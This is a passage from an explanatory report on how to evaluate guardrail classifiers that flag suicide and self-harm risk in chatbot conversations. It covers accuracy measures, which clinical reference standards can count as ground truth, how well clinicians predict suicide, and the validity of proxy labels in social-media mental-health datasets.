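# Evaluating multi-turn risk detection in conversational AI against clinical ground truth

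## What a guardrail classifier does in a conversation

A guardrail classifier is a separate, usually much smaller model that runs beside an AI chatbot and flags messages that call for a safety response. Chat services use these classifiers to detect violent, hateful and sexual content, and to notice when a user may be at risk of suicide, self-harm or harming someone else. Most classifiers give one verdict per message, but risk often becomes visible only over many messages, so it is hard to decide whether the classifier should have raised a flag, and at which message. To score a classifier, an evaluator needs a reference standard, which is a set of labels or outcomes to compare the flags with. Calling this standard "clinical ground truth" implies that its labels are clinically correct.

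### Scale of use and legal duties

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That would be 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. It warns that both figures are initial and could change materially as its definitions and methods change.

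*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), an NPR story from Michigan Public, describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at the age of 29. For months Rottenberg had confided in ChatGPT, using a prompt that told it to act as a therapist. The log ran to nearly 1,800 pages, much of it about recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. Rottenberg also told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that neither her parents nor her human therapist knew of, and it responded with advice that included 988, the US crisis line. Nobody can tell from the log whether a different response would have changed the outcome. But an evaluation that only checked whether the system answered an explicit statement with a referral would have counted that exchange as a success.

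New York and California now require some chatbots to respond to statements about suicide or self-harm. In New York, operators of an "AI companion" must have a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and refers the user to crisis services (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The law took effect on 5 November 2025 and carries civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*).

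California's SB 243 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. It bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless the operator maintains a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, including a crisis referral for users who express suicidal ideation. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they issued. They must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which the statute does not define. The yearly figure will be a count of flags, so it won't show how many flagged users were at risk or how many at-risk users the system missed.

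A second California statute, Adam's Law, keeps the referral duty for all users and adds duties towards children from July 2027. If an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct route to a crisis line (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). California defines a companion chatbot by what a system can do, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots too. Oregon and Washington have passed their own companion chatbot laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

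Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, object that SB 243 and the New York law cover only expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, and so leave out distress that emerges indirectly and gradually. An operator could plausibly comply with a classifier that catches only explicit statements.

### From score to response

When a user sends a message, the service passes it to the classifier, with or without the earlier messages. The classifier returns a score, which can be a number between 0 and 1, and the service compares it with a threshold its developers chose. If the score reaches the threshold, the service raises a flag, which triggers a response. Some classifiers return a category instead of a number. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) presents classifiers for mental health support that sort each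 user message into safe, self-harm risk or risk of harm to others. The paper describes the result as a signal for safety handling and rules out its use for diagnosis.

The mildest common response to a flag is a crisis banner. On Claude.ai, Anthropic runs a small model over active conversations, and a flag brings up a banner that directs the user to a helpline or a trained professional. Under Anthropic's published protocol, the banner also appears when people ask how to help someone else in distress and when a conversation involves fiction with significant themes of suicide. A flag on the draft of a novelist who is not at risk can therefore be correct under the protocol but an error under a clinical reference standard, which is based on the user's own risk. Evaluators need to know what a flag means before they count errors.

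A flag can also change the chatbot's reply, for instance by adjusting its tone. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a variant in which classifiers check the chatbot's responses and the service blocks those that go against the chatbot's safety training. OpenAI acknowledged that some content that should have been blocked was not, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity, and said that it was adjusting the thresholds.

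Human review is the most intrusive response. OpenAI sends the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others to a small team. The team can ban accounts and can refer a case to the police if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. In August 2025 the company said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. In May 2026 it added an optional feature called Trusted Contact. According to Michigan Public, if the reviewers see a serious safety concern, ChatGPT alerts a person the user has named in advance.

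Needlessly alerting a relative does much more harm than needlessly showing a banner, which irritates the user for a moment, so it makes sense to set a higher threshold for the alert. Farinhas and colleagues also warn that unnecessary escalation in a therapeutic setting can damage rapport and make people less willing to disclose.

The chatbot also has safety training, so it may respond well to a message that the classifier missed, or badly to one that it flagged. The chatbot and the classifier can also fail for different reasons. OpenAI reported that parts of its chatbot's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows long. A classifier that receives only a single message does not have that problem, but it cannot detect anything that builds up over several messages.

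### A conversation of 12 messages

Clinicians distinguish passive from active suicidal ideation. Passive ideation is a wish to be dead, or not to wake up, without thoughts of killing oneself. Active ideation is thinking about killing oneself, with or without a plan or intent to act. Many warning signs do not amount to either. An expert group of the American Association of Suicidology, whose work Peart and colleagues summarise, separated acute warning signs from a broader set. Acute signs, such as threatening suicide or talking about death, call for immediate help. The broader set, which includes hopelessness, withdrawal and changes in sleep or mood, calls for contact with a mental health professional.

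The invented conversation below contains both kinds of signs. A user is planning a parent's birthday dinner with a chatbot, and a message-level classifier scores each user message on its own against a threshold of 0.5.

| Message | What the user writes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for ideas for the dinner | 0.05 |
| 2 | Gives the budget and the number of guests | 0.05 |
| 3 | Mentions not having slept properly for weeks | 0.20 |
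| 4 | Asks for a vegetarian main course | 0.05 |
| 5 | Mentions no longer answering friends' messages | 0.25 |
| 6 | Asks for a shopping list | 0.05 |
| 7 | Says that nothing is going to get better | 0.30 |
| 8 | Asks for a shorter invitation | 0.05 |
| 9 | Says that the family would manage fine without them | 0.35 |
| 10 | Asks when to start cooking | 0.05 |
| 11 | Says that they are thinking of killing themselves | 0.90 |
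| 12 | Asks to see the shopping list again | 0.05 |

The classifier raises its only flag at message 11. Three clinicians read the same conversation and mark the onset, the message at which risk has become visible. One chooses message 7, where hopelessness appears in addition to the earlier signs. Another chooses message 9, which could be passive ideation, and the third chooses message 11, which shows active ideation. The flag is four messages late, two messages late or on time, depending on whose onset is used.

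The flag would have come earlier with a lower threshold, at message 7 for 0.3 and at message 3 for 0.2. But at 0.2, the service would also flag other users who mention nothing more alarming than poor sleep.

### What the classifier reads and what it judges

Calling a classifier "multi-turn" can confuse two separate choices. The input may be a single message or a message with its history, and the verdict may apply to a message or to the whole conversation. Either kind of input can be combined with either kind of verdict.

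The classifier in the example evaluates each message separately. It receives message 9 without the surrounding messages, gives it a score of 0.35 and lets it pass.

MindGuard takes the current user message and the full conversation before it as input, and classifies whether the current message introduces risk signals that change how the system should handle the interaction. Under this definition, it could correctly label message 12, the request for the shopping list, as safe even though its input includes message 11. The label describes only what message 12 adds, so the user may still be in as much danger as at message 11.

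A service can also score each message separately and flag the conversation as soon as one score reaches the threshold. This rule flags the example because of message 11. If the user had stopped after message 10, the rule would have classified the conversation as safe despite its four warning signs.

Finally, a model can read the whole transcript and return a single verdict. It can weigh poor sleep, withdrawal and hopelessness together, but if it runs only after the conversation ends, its verdict comes too late to help during it. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) argues that evaluators should treat the dialogue as the basic unit when they assess chatbots for mental health safety, just as examiners judge trainee doctors on the whole interview and not just its last sentence. Morrin is writing about the chatbot's behaviour, but the argument applies equally to a classifier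 that monitors the user.

The input can also include information from earlier conversations. A request that looks ordinary may mean something else if the user has shown signs of distress before, possibly in a different chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes on earlier safety-relevant context. The company keeps these notes for a limited time and gives them to the chatbot when they are relevant to a serious concern.

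### The basic measures of accuracy

Suppose that a classifier gives a verdict on each of 1,000 conversations and that the reference standard counts 20 of them as risky.

| | Risky | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of risky cases that the classifier flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of safe cases that it does not flag, 931 of 980, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flagged cases that are risky, only 16 of 65, or about 25%.

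Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common risk is. Suppose 0.15% of users are at risk, a figure borrowed from OpenAI for illustration, and sensitivity and specificity stay at 80% and 95%. Among 100,000 users, the classifier would flag 120 of the 150 at risk and about 4,990 of the others, so roughly 2.3% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI gives the similar example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

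Test sets usually contain far more risk than ordinary traffic. Farinhas and colleagues collected role-played conversations between psychologists and a chatbot, and other psychologists labelled 1,134 user messages in 67 of them. They judged 3.7% of the messages unsafe, but 25.4% of the conversations contained at least one unsafe message, so the rate of risk depends heavily on whether messages or conversations are counted. With a quarter of conversations risky, the classifier from the table would reach a positive predictive value of about 84%, but that figure would not predict its performance in deployment. Plain accuracy is also of little use here, because a classifier that never raised a flag would label 96.3% of the messages correctly while missing every unsafe one.

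All the measures so far assume a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the false positive rate, and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one against the other. The area under the curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen risky case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

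A classifier can rank every risky message above all the others and still miss some risky messages. For the clinician who placed onset at message 7, the messages with warning signs from there on (7, 9 and 11) count as risky. They score 0.30, 0.35 and 0.90, and the highest score among the other messages is 0.25, so the area under the curve is 1. But at the threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags only message 11, a sensitivity of 33%. Sensitivity is 50% with onset at message 9 and 100% with onset at message 11, while the area stays at 1.

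## What can count as clinical ground truth

The "risk" a guardrail classifier detects can refer to what the user has expressed, the user's present mental state, or a future event such as a suicide attempt. Each needs its own reference standard, because a classifier can be right about one and wrong about another.

### Three targets

Take four invented users who each send a chatbot one message.

| User | What the user writes | Present state | Following month |
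|---|---|---|---|
| A | Says that they are thinking of killing themselves | Active suicidal ideation | No attempt, after a friend helps them get treatment |
| B | Says that they are thinking of killing themselves | Active suicidal ideation | Suicide attempt |
| C | Asks for a recipe | Active suicidal ideation | No attempt |
| D | Says that they attempted suicide ten years ago | No suicidal ideation | No attempt |

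Suppose a classifier flags every message about the user's own suicidal thoughts or attempts, past or present, so it flags A, B and D but not C. If the target is what users express, all four decisions are correct. If the target is their present state, the classifier missed C and wrongly flagged D. If the target is an attempt in the following month, it was right to flag B and not C, but wrong to flag A and D.

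A and B wrote the same thing in the same state, so no classifier could use these messages to tell them apart. C was also in that state but, unlike A, did not mention it.

Published systems and datasets use different targets. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes Ash, a mental health support chatbot with a separate classifier that checks users' messages for signs of suicidal ideation or self-harm. When the classifier flags a message, a crisis banner appears. This may also happen when a user refers to suicide in the past, so D might well see the banner. *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025) defines four "risk levels" entirely by what a post expresses. C's request would fall into the lowest level, for posts with no explicit expression concerning suicide, and D's message into the highest, called "attempt". These labels are reasonable descriptions of what the two messages express,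 but they rank the present danger to C and D in the wrong order.

Content moderation involves another judgement, about how harmful a post is. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) distinguishes this from the risk to the post's author, and warns that researchers use the name "suicide content detection" for detecting either one. A post that encourages others to harm themselves can be very harmful even if its author is in no danger.

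### Later outcomes

To find out whether a classifier predicts suicide attempts, researchers have to follow people and learn who attempts suicide. Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, followed psychiatric patients from a Boston emergency department using medical records and surveys. Over two years they approached 2,532 patients, of whom 1,818 completed the first survey and only 1,102 answered again a month later. After weighting for the dropouts, they estimated that 12.9% had attempted suicide within one month and 22.0% within six. Attempts are much rarer among ordinary chatbot users, so a study of those users would have to be much larger.

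Health records also contain errors. *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach* uses diagnosis codes to identify suicide attempts among more than 3.7 million patients in five US health care systems. Experts checked the codes against the medical records and found a positive predictive value above 70%, so up to three in ten coded attempts could be wrong.

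Patients' reports differ from the records in both directions. *Using Data Linkage to Investigate Inconsistent Reporting of Self-Harm and Questionnaire Non-Response* summarises a Danish study of 243 patients admitted to hospital after an attempt. At a follow-up one year later, hospital records listed seven attempts that the patients did not report, and nine patients reported an attempt that the records did not list. Nock and colleagues counted an attempt if either source contained it, which finds more of the real attempts but also includes the false ones from both sources.

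A harder problem is that treatment changes the outcome. If a flag leads to help and the help prevents an attempt, the flag will look like a false positive, as it does for user A. Nock and colleagues asked emergency clinicians how likely each patient was to attempt suicide if untreated, but could only observe what patients did after whatever care they received.

A label taken from a health record may not describe an outcome. Garg, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Labels*, examined ScAN, a dataset of suicidal behaviour built from hospital notes. They argue that its labels reflect what clinicians chose to document, how a single annotator read it, and how those readings were combined into one label per hospital stay. Notes with the same label differed in whether they described the past or the present and in how certain the clinician was.

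### Structured instruments

Clinicians assess a person's present state with standard sets of questions. The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) grades suicidal ideation on five levels, from a wish to be dead to active ideation with a specific plan and intent, and covers suicidal behaviour separately. The PHQ-9 and the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II) are depression questionnaires of 9 and 21 items, each with only one item on suicidal thoughts.

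A depression score is a poor label for suicide risk. Each PHQ-9 item scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 20 or more counts as severe depression. Someone with no suicidal thoughts can score 24 from the other eight items, while someone who has suicidal thoughts nearly every day but no other symptoms scores 3.

Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, call a structured or semi-structured interview by a clinician the gold standard for assessing mental disorders. They acknowledge that interviewing enough people for computational research may cost too much. Questionnaires are cheaper, but respondents can lack insight into their own condition, and some tend to agree with whatever an item states. A questionnaire may also perform poorly outside the setting it was designed for. The PHQ-9, designed for primary care, has low specificity and positive predictive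 value in specialist mental health services.

Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual Facebook posts*, compared 83,292 posts by 1,002 Facebook users with clinically valid information about the users. A model that predicted suicide risk directly from the posts reached an area under the curve of about 0.61. A second model, which also learned to predict personality traits, psychosocial risks and psychiatric disorders, reached 0.69 to 0.76. Its predictions did not rely on explicit mentions of suicide. These scores are not comparable with the higher ones of classifiers scored against labels of the text, because the target here is harder to predict.

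An instrument also gives one result per person for a whole period, which is two weeks for both depression questionnaires. That result can help show whether a user was at risk during a conversation, but it can't identify the message where the risk became visible.

### Clinicians' labels and therapists' actions

Annotators who read a transcript can label every message, so they can mark the onset of risk. They may label the words themselves or the state they infer from them. *Beyond the Flag* grades posts on a scale derived from the C-SSRS, but the C-SSRS itself depends on someone answering questions. A clinician who reads that a user "can't do this any more" cannot ask what "this" is, and has to guess or follow a rule in the annotation guidelines.

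Expert labelling is slow and distressing, so the datasets tend to be small. *Beyond the Flag* cites a recent benchmark of harmful suicide content with 452 expert-labelled instances.

A treating therapist usually knows more about a patient than an annotator does, and the therapist's response to a message records what they thought it required. Bantilan, Malgaroli and colleagues, in *Just in time crisis response*, used such responses to build an alert system for therapy by written message. They built a proxy model from the points where therapists had carried out a suicide prevention intervention, and used it to find patients who had expressed suicidality. Human experts then rated what those patients had written as no risk, risk factors, ideation, method or plan. The team trained a classifier on these ratings, which covered 85,216 sentences from 1,864 patients. The classifier used the words in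 each sentence but not their order, and separated risk from non-risk content with an area under the curve of 0.83.

The therapists' actions required no extra work, since they were part of treatment, but researchers need access to confidential therapy transcripts to use them. The actions can also be wrong as labels, because a therapist may miss a warning sign or run a safety check as a routine precaution. Patients whose therapists noticed nothing were probably less likely to reach the expert raters, so the classifier may miss the same signs the therapists missed. And because the final labels came from the raters, the area of 0.83 measures agreement with people who read the text, not how often the system would find a patient whom the therapist had overlooked.

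Some services record both the result of an instrument and the clinician's response to it. *A Digital Approach for Addressing Suicidal Ideation and Behaviors* describes a platform for youth mental health services. Young people complete the C-SSRS and a second questionnaire on the platform, and if their answers suggest high suicidality, it notifies the treating clinician, who logs the action taken. The log records how a clinician responded to a real patient, but the questionnaire answers prompted that response, so the two aren't independent evidence.

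The easiest label to obtain is a proxy inferred from behaviour, such as membership of a depression forum or a statement like "I have depression". Researchers can collect millions of these without contacting anybody. They use the proxy to stand in for a person's condition, but it directly measures only what the person joined or declared. Shani and Stade note that such signals have poor external validity.

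### The argument for clinicians' labels

Of these standards, clinicians' labels of the text are the ones that evaluators can most easily apply to a chatbot conversation message by message. To call them ground truth, an evaluator has to accept four premises:

1. The clinicians and the classifier judge the same target.
2. Other clinicians would give the same labels.
3. Clinicians can judge the target accurately.
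4. The transcript contains the information they need to do so.

If all four are true, a classifier that departs from the labels is wrong.

Whether annotators rate the same target depends on their instructions. An annotator asked to rate "risk" from 0 to 3 may rate the wording, the person's state or the chance of an attempt, and two annotators may choose differently without noticing. Evaluators can largely solve this by naming the target and giving examples such as users C and D.

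Whether other clinicians would agree is an empirical question, and they often disagree. Even if they agreed, they could be wrong. Three clinicians who read C's request for a recipe would all agree that it shows no risk, but that would be wrong as a judgement of C's state.

Clinicians' accuracy depends on what they are judging. Psychologists are well placed to recognise passive ideation in a sentence, since the category comes from their own field. A researcher could check labels of a user's present state by having a different clinician interview the user on the same day. A large body of evidence already exists on how accurately clinicians predict future events.

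### How well clinicians predict suicide and self-harm

The UK's National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health (NCISH) collects data on every patient who dies by suicide within a year of contact with specialist services. In 2015, it counted 1,538 such deaths. *The assessment of clinical risk in mental health services* (NCISH, 2018) gives the often-cited figure that, at the final contact, clinicians had judged 88% of these patients to be at low or no immediate risk.

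The 88% figure covers only people who died, so it is not an overall error rate and doesn't show how informative the ratings are. If clinicians rate 99% of all their patients as low or no risk, then 1% of patients overall have a higher rating, compared with 12% of those who died, and the ratings carry a lot of information. If clinicians instead rate 88% of all patients as low or no risk, they rated those who died no differently from anyone else, and the ratings carry no information.

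There are other reasons for caution. The clinicians judged *immediate* risk, but a patient could die up to a year after the final contact, so some judgements may have been right when made. Patients who received a high rating, got more care and survived do not appear in the data. The clinicians also filled in the inquiry's questionnaire after the death, when they knew the outcome.

An evaluator who used these judgements as labels for later suicide would mark 88% of the people who died as safe. A smaller Australian study, *Suicide risk assessment in a large public mental health service* (Wyder, Ray and colleagues, 2021), found a similar pattern among 68 people who died by suicide within 31 days of contact with the service. About 70% had had a formal risk assessment. Clinicians had classified 75% as low risk and nobody as high risk.

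Measuring accuracy requires following patients who survive as well as those who die. *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm* (Woodford, Spittal and colleagues) pooled eight evaluations, with 22,499 predictions in total, in which clinicians classified hospital patients without a risk scale. Most used repeated self-harm as the outcome, which is much more common than suicide. Sensitivity was 31% (confidence interval 18% to 50%) and specificity was 85%.

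Of the patients whom clinicians classified as high risk, 22% later harmed themselves, and 89% of the low-risk group did not. The 89% is only slightly better than what a clinician would have achieved by calling everyone low risk. About 14% of the predictions concerned patients who later harmed themselves, so that clinician would have been right about 86% of the time. Woodford and colleagues concluded that the predictions were too inaccurate to be clinically useful.

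In the Boston study, a model built on emergency clinicians' assessments reached an area under the curve of 0.67 for attempts within one month and 0.60 for attempts within six months. A model built on patients' own answers to a questionnaire, which took about 25 minutes, reached 0.76 and 0.77 for the same periods. Nock and colleagues note that patients often disclose sensitive information more readily to a computer than to a clinician. A chatbot might benefit from this too, but a classifier that only reads the conversation can't ask questions.

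Research studies, like clinicians, have predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviors poorly. The main meta-analysis of the field, *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), combined 365 studies from 50 years and found that prediction was only slightly better than chance and had not improved. Few of the studies had examined risk factors in combination, and the paper recommended moving to machine learning.

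Machine learning has since been tried on a large scale, with modest results. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies with 35 million records. Positive predictive values ranged from 6% to 17%, and the algorithms did no better than the older risk scales. Much of the difficulty is again that the outcome is rare. About 0.01% of the general population die by suicide each year, so even if an algorithm flagged people at ten times that risk, only about 0.1% of them would die by suicide within a year.

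In these studies, clinicians and algorithms predicted attempts over the following weeks or months, whereas a guardrail classifier must support a decision within seconds. Prediction over the next few hours might be easier. The Boston clinicians did slightly better over one month than over six, but the difference is within the margin of error. Until someone tests the shorter period, there is no good reason to treat clinicians' labels as ground truth about future attempts.

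Guidance for mental health services has moved away from prediction. NCISH advises against using risk tools to predict suicidal behaviour and says that a score should not determine treatment. HSSIB, England's health services safety investigator, wants organisations to stop asking for evidence of tools that sort patients into high, medium and low risk. When NCISH surveyed all 85 UK mental health services, the score or outcome still determined how staff managed the patient for 94% of the main tools. Woodford and colleagues and Spittal and colleagues both recommend that services assess each patient's needs. An evaluator who asks clinicians to sort users into high, medium and low risk is copying a practice that this guidance tells services to abandon.

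### What a transcript leaves out

Morrin disputes the premise that a transcript contains enough information to measure the user's mental state. Two users can write similar things while in very different states, for instance one agitated and the other calm. The patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, and a patient whose speech is disorganised may pose no danger to anyone. If Morrin is right, more annotators or better guidelines will not supply the missing information.

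The argument is strongest against claims of certainty. It means that there is a limit to how well any reader, human or machine, can judge risk from transcripts, and that nobody can find this limit by studying transcripts alone. It doesn't show that transcripts are uninformative, and the results of Ophir and colleagues suggest that everyday writing carries some information about suicide risk.

Morrin therefore proposes collecting information about the person as well. After short conversations, researchers could ask participants how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to continue, and could track their sleep that night. For serious harm, clinicians would report suspected chatbot-related episodes and invite patients to donate their transcripts. With consent, researchers would then link the transcripts to later admissions, medication changes and self-harm in health records. Safeguards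 would include storing identifying details separately, using secure research environments and strictly limiting access.

Researchers already link clinical text to outcomes. In *Clinician-recalled quoted speech in electronic health records and risk of suicide attempt*, Jayasinghe, Bittar and colleagues (2020) linked the records of a South London mental health provider to hospital data and identified 1,503 people admitted after a suicide attempt. They compared each person's notes from the 30 days before admission with notes from a control period. A similar study of chatbots could compare a user's conversations shortly before an attempt with that user's earlier ones.

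The small number of events would be a problem, though. If 10,000 ordinary users donated their transcripts and researchers followed them for a year, about one would die by suicide and about 150 would harm themselves, at the general-population rates that Spittal and colleagues use. Recruiting through clinics, as Morrin suggests, would yield more events per participant but would miss people who never see a clinician. People who agree to donate may also differ from those who have something to hide. Linkage would also not solve the treatment problem.

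### Responding to what is expressed

A defender of transcript labels can reply that a guardrail only has to respond well to what the user expresses, without knowing what they really think or predicting what they will do. Someone who writes that they are thinking of killing themselves should be offered help, whether or not they would ever have made an attempt. On this view, the flags on A and B were equally correct, regardless of what happened in the following month.

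This reply fits how some systems already work. *Beyond the Flag* links each of its levels to a graded clinical response. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a two-stage guardrail in which a classifier flags possible risk and a reasoning step then separates "clinically actionable risk" from ambiguous disclosures. Peart and colleagues had three community mental health support workers decide what response each scenario in their chatbot tests required. All three focus on what to do now, which is close to the needs-based assessment that the suicide researchers recommend.

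The word "expressed" is the weak point. If it covers only explicit statements, the guardrail need not respond to the user in the birthday-dinner conversation until message 11. If it covers everything a conversation suggests when read as a whole, annotators must again interpret poor sleep and unanswered messages, and clinicians may disagree about what those signs require. The second reading is more useful for a service meant to act early, but evaluators who adopt it should describe their labels as clinicians' judgements that a response was needed.

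Separately, only information about users can show whether the response does any good. Morrin suggests checking whether the system escalated when it should have and whether the person then engaged with support. A reference standard based on expression also limits what a service can claim. A sensitivity of 90% means that the classifier flagged 90% of the cases in which a user expressed something that needed a response. The service can't claim that it found 90% of the users who were in danger, because people like user C are not counted among the misses.

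## Whether the labels in mental-health text datasets are valid

Researchers usually train and test classifiers for mental-health risk on labelled posts from Reddit or Twitter. Many of the labels are proxies based on a keyword search or the forum where a post appeared. A classifier can match these labels almost perfectly and still be poor at recognising the condition.

### Construct validity and external validity

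A label has construct validity if it measures what its name says it measures. A "depressed" label based on forum membership needs separate evidence that the people it is applied to are depressed. A classifier has external validity if it works about as well on people and in settings outside the data used to develop it.

Testing on a held-out part of the same dataset reveals neither problem. Suppose a depression forum has 1,000 members, of whom 600 are depressed and 400 are worried relatives. A researcher labels all 1,000 as depressed and picks 1,000 people without depression from other forums as controls. A classifier that recognises forum members perfectly will have a measured positive predictive value of 100%, because the test labels contain the same mistake as the training labels, but only 60% of the people it flags will be depressed.

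### How proxy labels are made

The most common proxy is a self-reported diagnosis. Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues (2018), in *SMHD*, searched Reddit posts from 2006 to 2017 for statements such as "I was officially diagnosed with ADHD last year". They counted a user as diagnosed if a diagnosis phrase appeared within 40 characters of the name of one of nine conditions. They took the names from the headings of DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, and added synonyms, abbreviations and common misspellings. They dropped users who also matched a negative pattern, such as "I was never clinically diagnosed".

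Controls needed at least 50 posts, and none of their posts could contain a mental-health term or appear in a mental-health forum. Each control also had to share a forum with the diagnosed user and have between half and twice as many posts. The team deleted the diagnosed users' mental-health posts so that a classifier could use only their posts about other topics. The dataset has 20,406 diagnosed users and 335,952 controls.

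Cohan and colleagues checked 900 matching posts by hand and found an average precision of 95.8%. In a typical error, someone reported a diagnosis of depression and also mentioned "an anxiety problem", which the search counted as a diagnosis of anxiety. This figure measures how often a matching post really reports the diagnosis, not whether the report is true or whether the person still has the condition. Shani and Stade note that people's reports of a past depression diagnosis agree only modestly with diagnostic interviews.

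Someone with depression who never mentions it on Reddit can be labeled a control. The controls also never mentioned mental health in 50 or more posts, which isn't true of everyone without a diagnosis.

The results depend heavily on the search criteria. In *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) began with a loose search that required only a diagnosis phrase and the name of a condition anywhere in the same post. Of the 12,724 posts it found, 4,679 (37%) met stricter criteria that excluded denials, uncertainty, quotations of other people and descriptions of symptoms alone. They treat even these posts as evidence of what the poster wrote and make no claim about the poster's clinical status.

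Forum membership is an even simpler proxy. Researchers who use it label posts from a depression forum as positive and posts from elsewhere as negative, but relatives, professionals and campaigners also post in depression forums.

Some datasets also copy a person's label to all of that person's posts. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that this mislabels many posts. They listed four or five kinds of difficulty for each condition and searched users' posts for matching words. Even in the period when these words were most common, the average post matched no more than about 6% of the kinds listed for its author's condition. The true share is probably higher, because the word search missed many cases that human coders noticed. Still, most posts by someone with a diagnosis are probably about something else.

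### A test on patients with schizophrenia

In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) tested three proxies for schizophrenia on people whose diagnosis clinicians had confirmed. The first proxy was following the Twitter account of a schizophrenia support organisation. The second was tweeting that one had been diagnosed with schizophrenia. For the third, two psychiatrists read such tweets together with the ten tweets before and after, and kept the users whose reports they judged genuine. The controls for each group were users with similar Twitter accounts who had not mentioned schizophrenia.

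The clinical group consisted of 88 patients with schizophrenia and 55 healthy controls, who donated their Facebook or Twitter archives. The team set aside 20 patients and 9 controls for testing and trained a fourth model on the rest. All four models used the same kinds of features: the 500 most frequent words and short phrases, plus about 50 measures of emotional, cognitive and grammatical language.

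The table compares each model's area under the ROC curve (AUC) in cross-validation with its AUC on the 29 people set aside. In cross-validation, researchers repeatedly train a model on part of a dataset and test it on the rest. The last two columns show which of those 29 people each model flagged.

| Source of training labels | Labelled users / controls | AUC, own data | AUC, patient test | Patients flagged | Healthy controls flagged |
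|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the organisation | 861 / 539 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 of 20 | 5 of 9 |
| Self-reported diagnosis | 412 / 345 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 of 20 | 7 of 9 |
| Self-report judged genuine | 153 / 107 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 of 20 | 8 of 9 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 68 / 46 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 of 20 | 1 of 9 |

The model trained on followers had the best score on its own data and the worst on the patients. Its AUC of 0.20 means it ranked a random patient above a random healthy control only 20% of the time, so it would have done better with its scores reversed. Having psychiatrists check the labels helped somewhat, but the model trained on the checked labels still flagged 23 of the 29 people, including almost all the healthy ones.

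The words the models relied on explain much of this. The follower model treated "mental health", "illness" and "help" as signs of schizophrenia, and swear words as signs that a person did not have it. It flagged a healthy participant who used phrases like "mentally ill" casually, and missed a patient who swore a lot. The model based on the psychiatrists' selection missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies. Ernala and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to recognise people who speak openly about schizophrenia or look for support on Twitter, which the patients in the study did not do on social media.

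Part of the fall may be due to the change of platform, since about 99% of the clinical group's posts came from Facebook and all the proxy data came from Twitter. The team found that word use on the two platforms was similar on average, but that is a coarse check. The model trained on patients also had an advantage because its training and test data came from the same recruitment effort. There were only nine healthy controls, so one extra false alarm lowers the specificity by 11 percentage points. The exact size of each fall is therefore uncertain, though a drop from 0.95 to 0.20 is too large to be due to chance.

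De Choudhury (2025), in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes*, looks back on this study, which she co-wrote. She blames the gap on relying too much on behavioural proxies and focusing too much on scale. She recommends datasets with clinical information from people who consent to donate their posts.

### Human and automatic labels of distress

A shortcut is a feature that lets a model score well because it happens to accompany the label in a particular dataset, although the label isn't meant to measure it. The words "mental health" were a shortcut for the model trained on followers. In *The Divergence Hypothesis*, Hassan (2026) tested whether word-based shortcuts help a model more with automatic labels than with labels from people.

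Hassan used 12,906 posts from four datasets. In two of them, human annotators had judged whether each post expressed distress. The other two had automatic labels, based on self-reported diagnoses for the Twitter posts and on forums and keywords for the Reddit posts.

Hassan then trained simple models on different features of the text. "Style" features included punctuation, sentence rhythm, negation and the frequency of broad word categories such as emotion. "Surface" features were strings of three to five characters, which largely capture the specific words in a post. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for distressed posts and the F1 for the others. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value.

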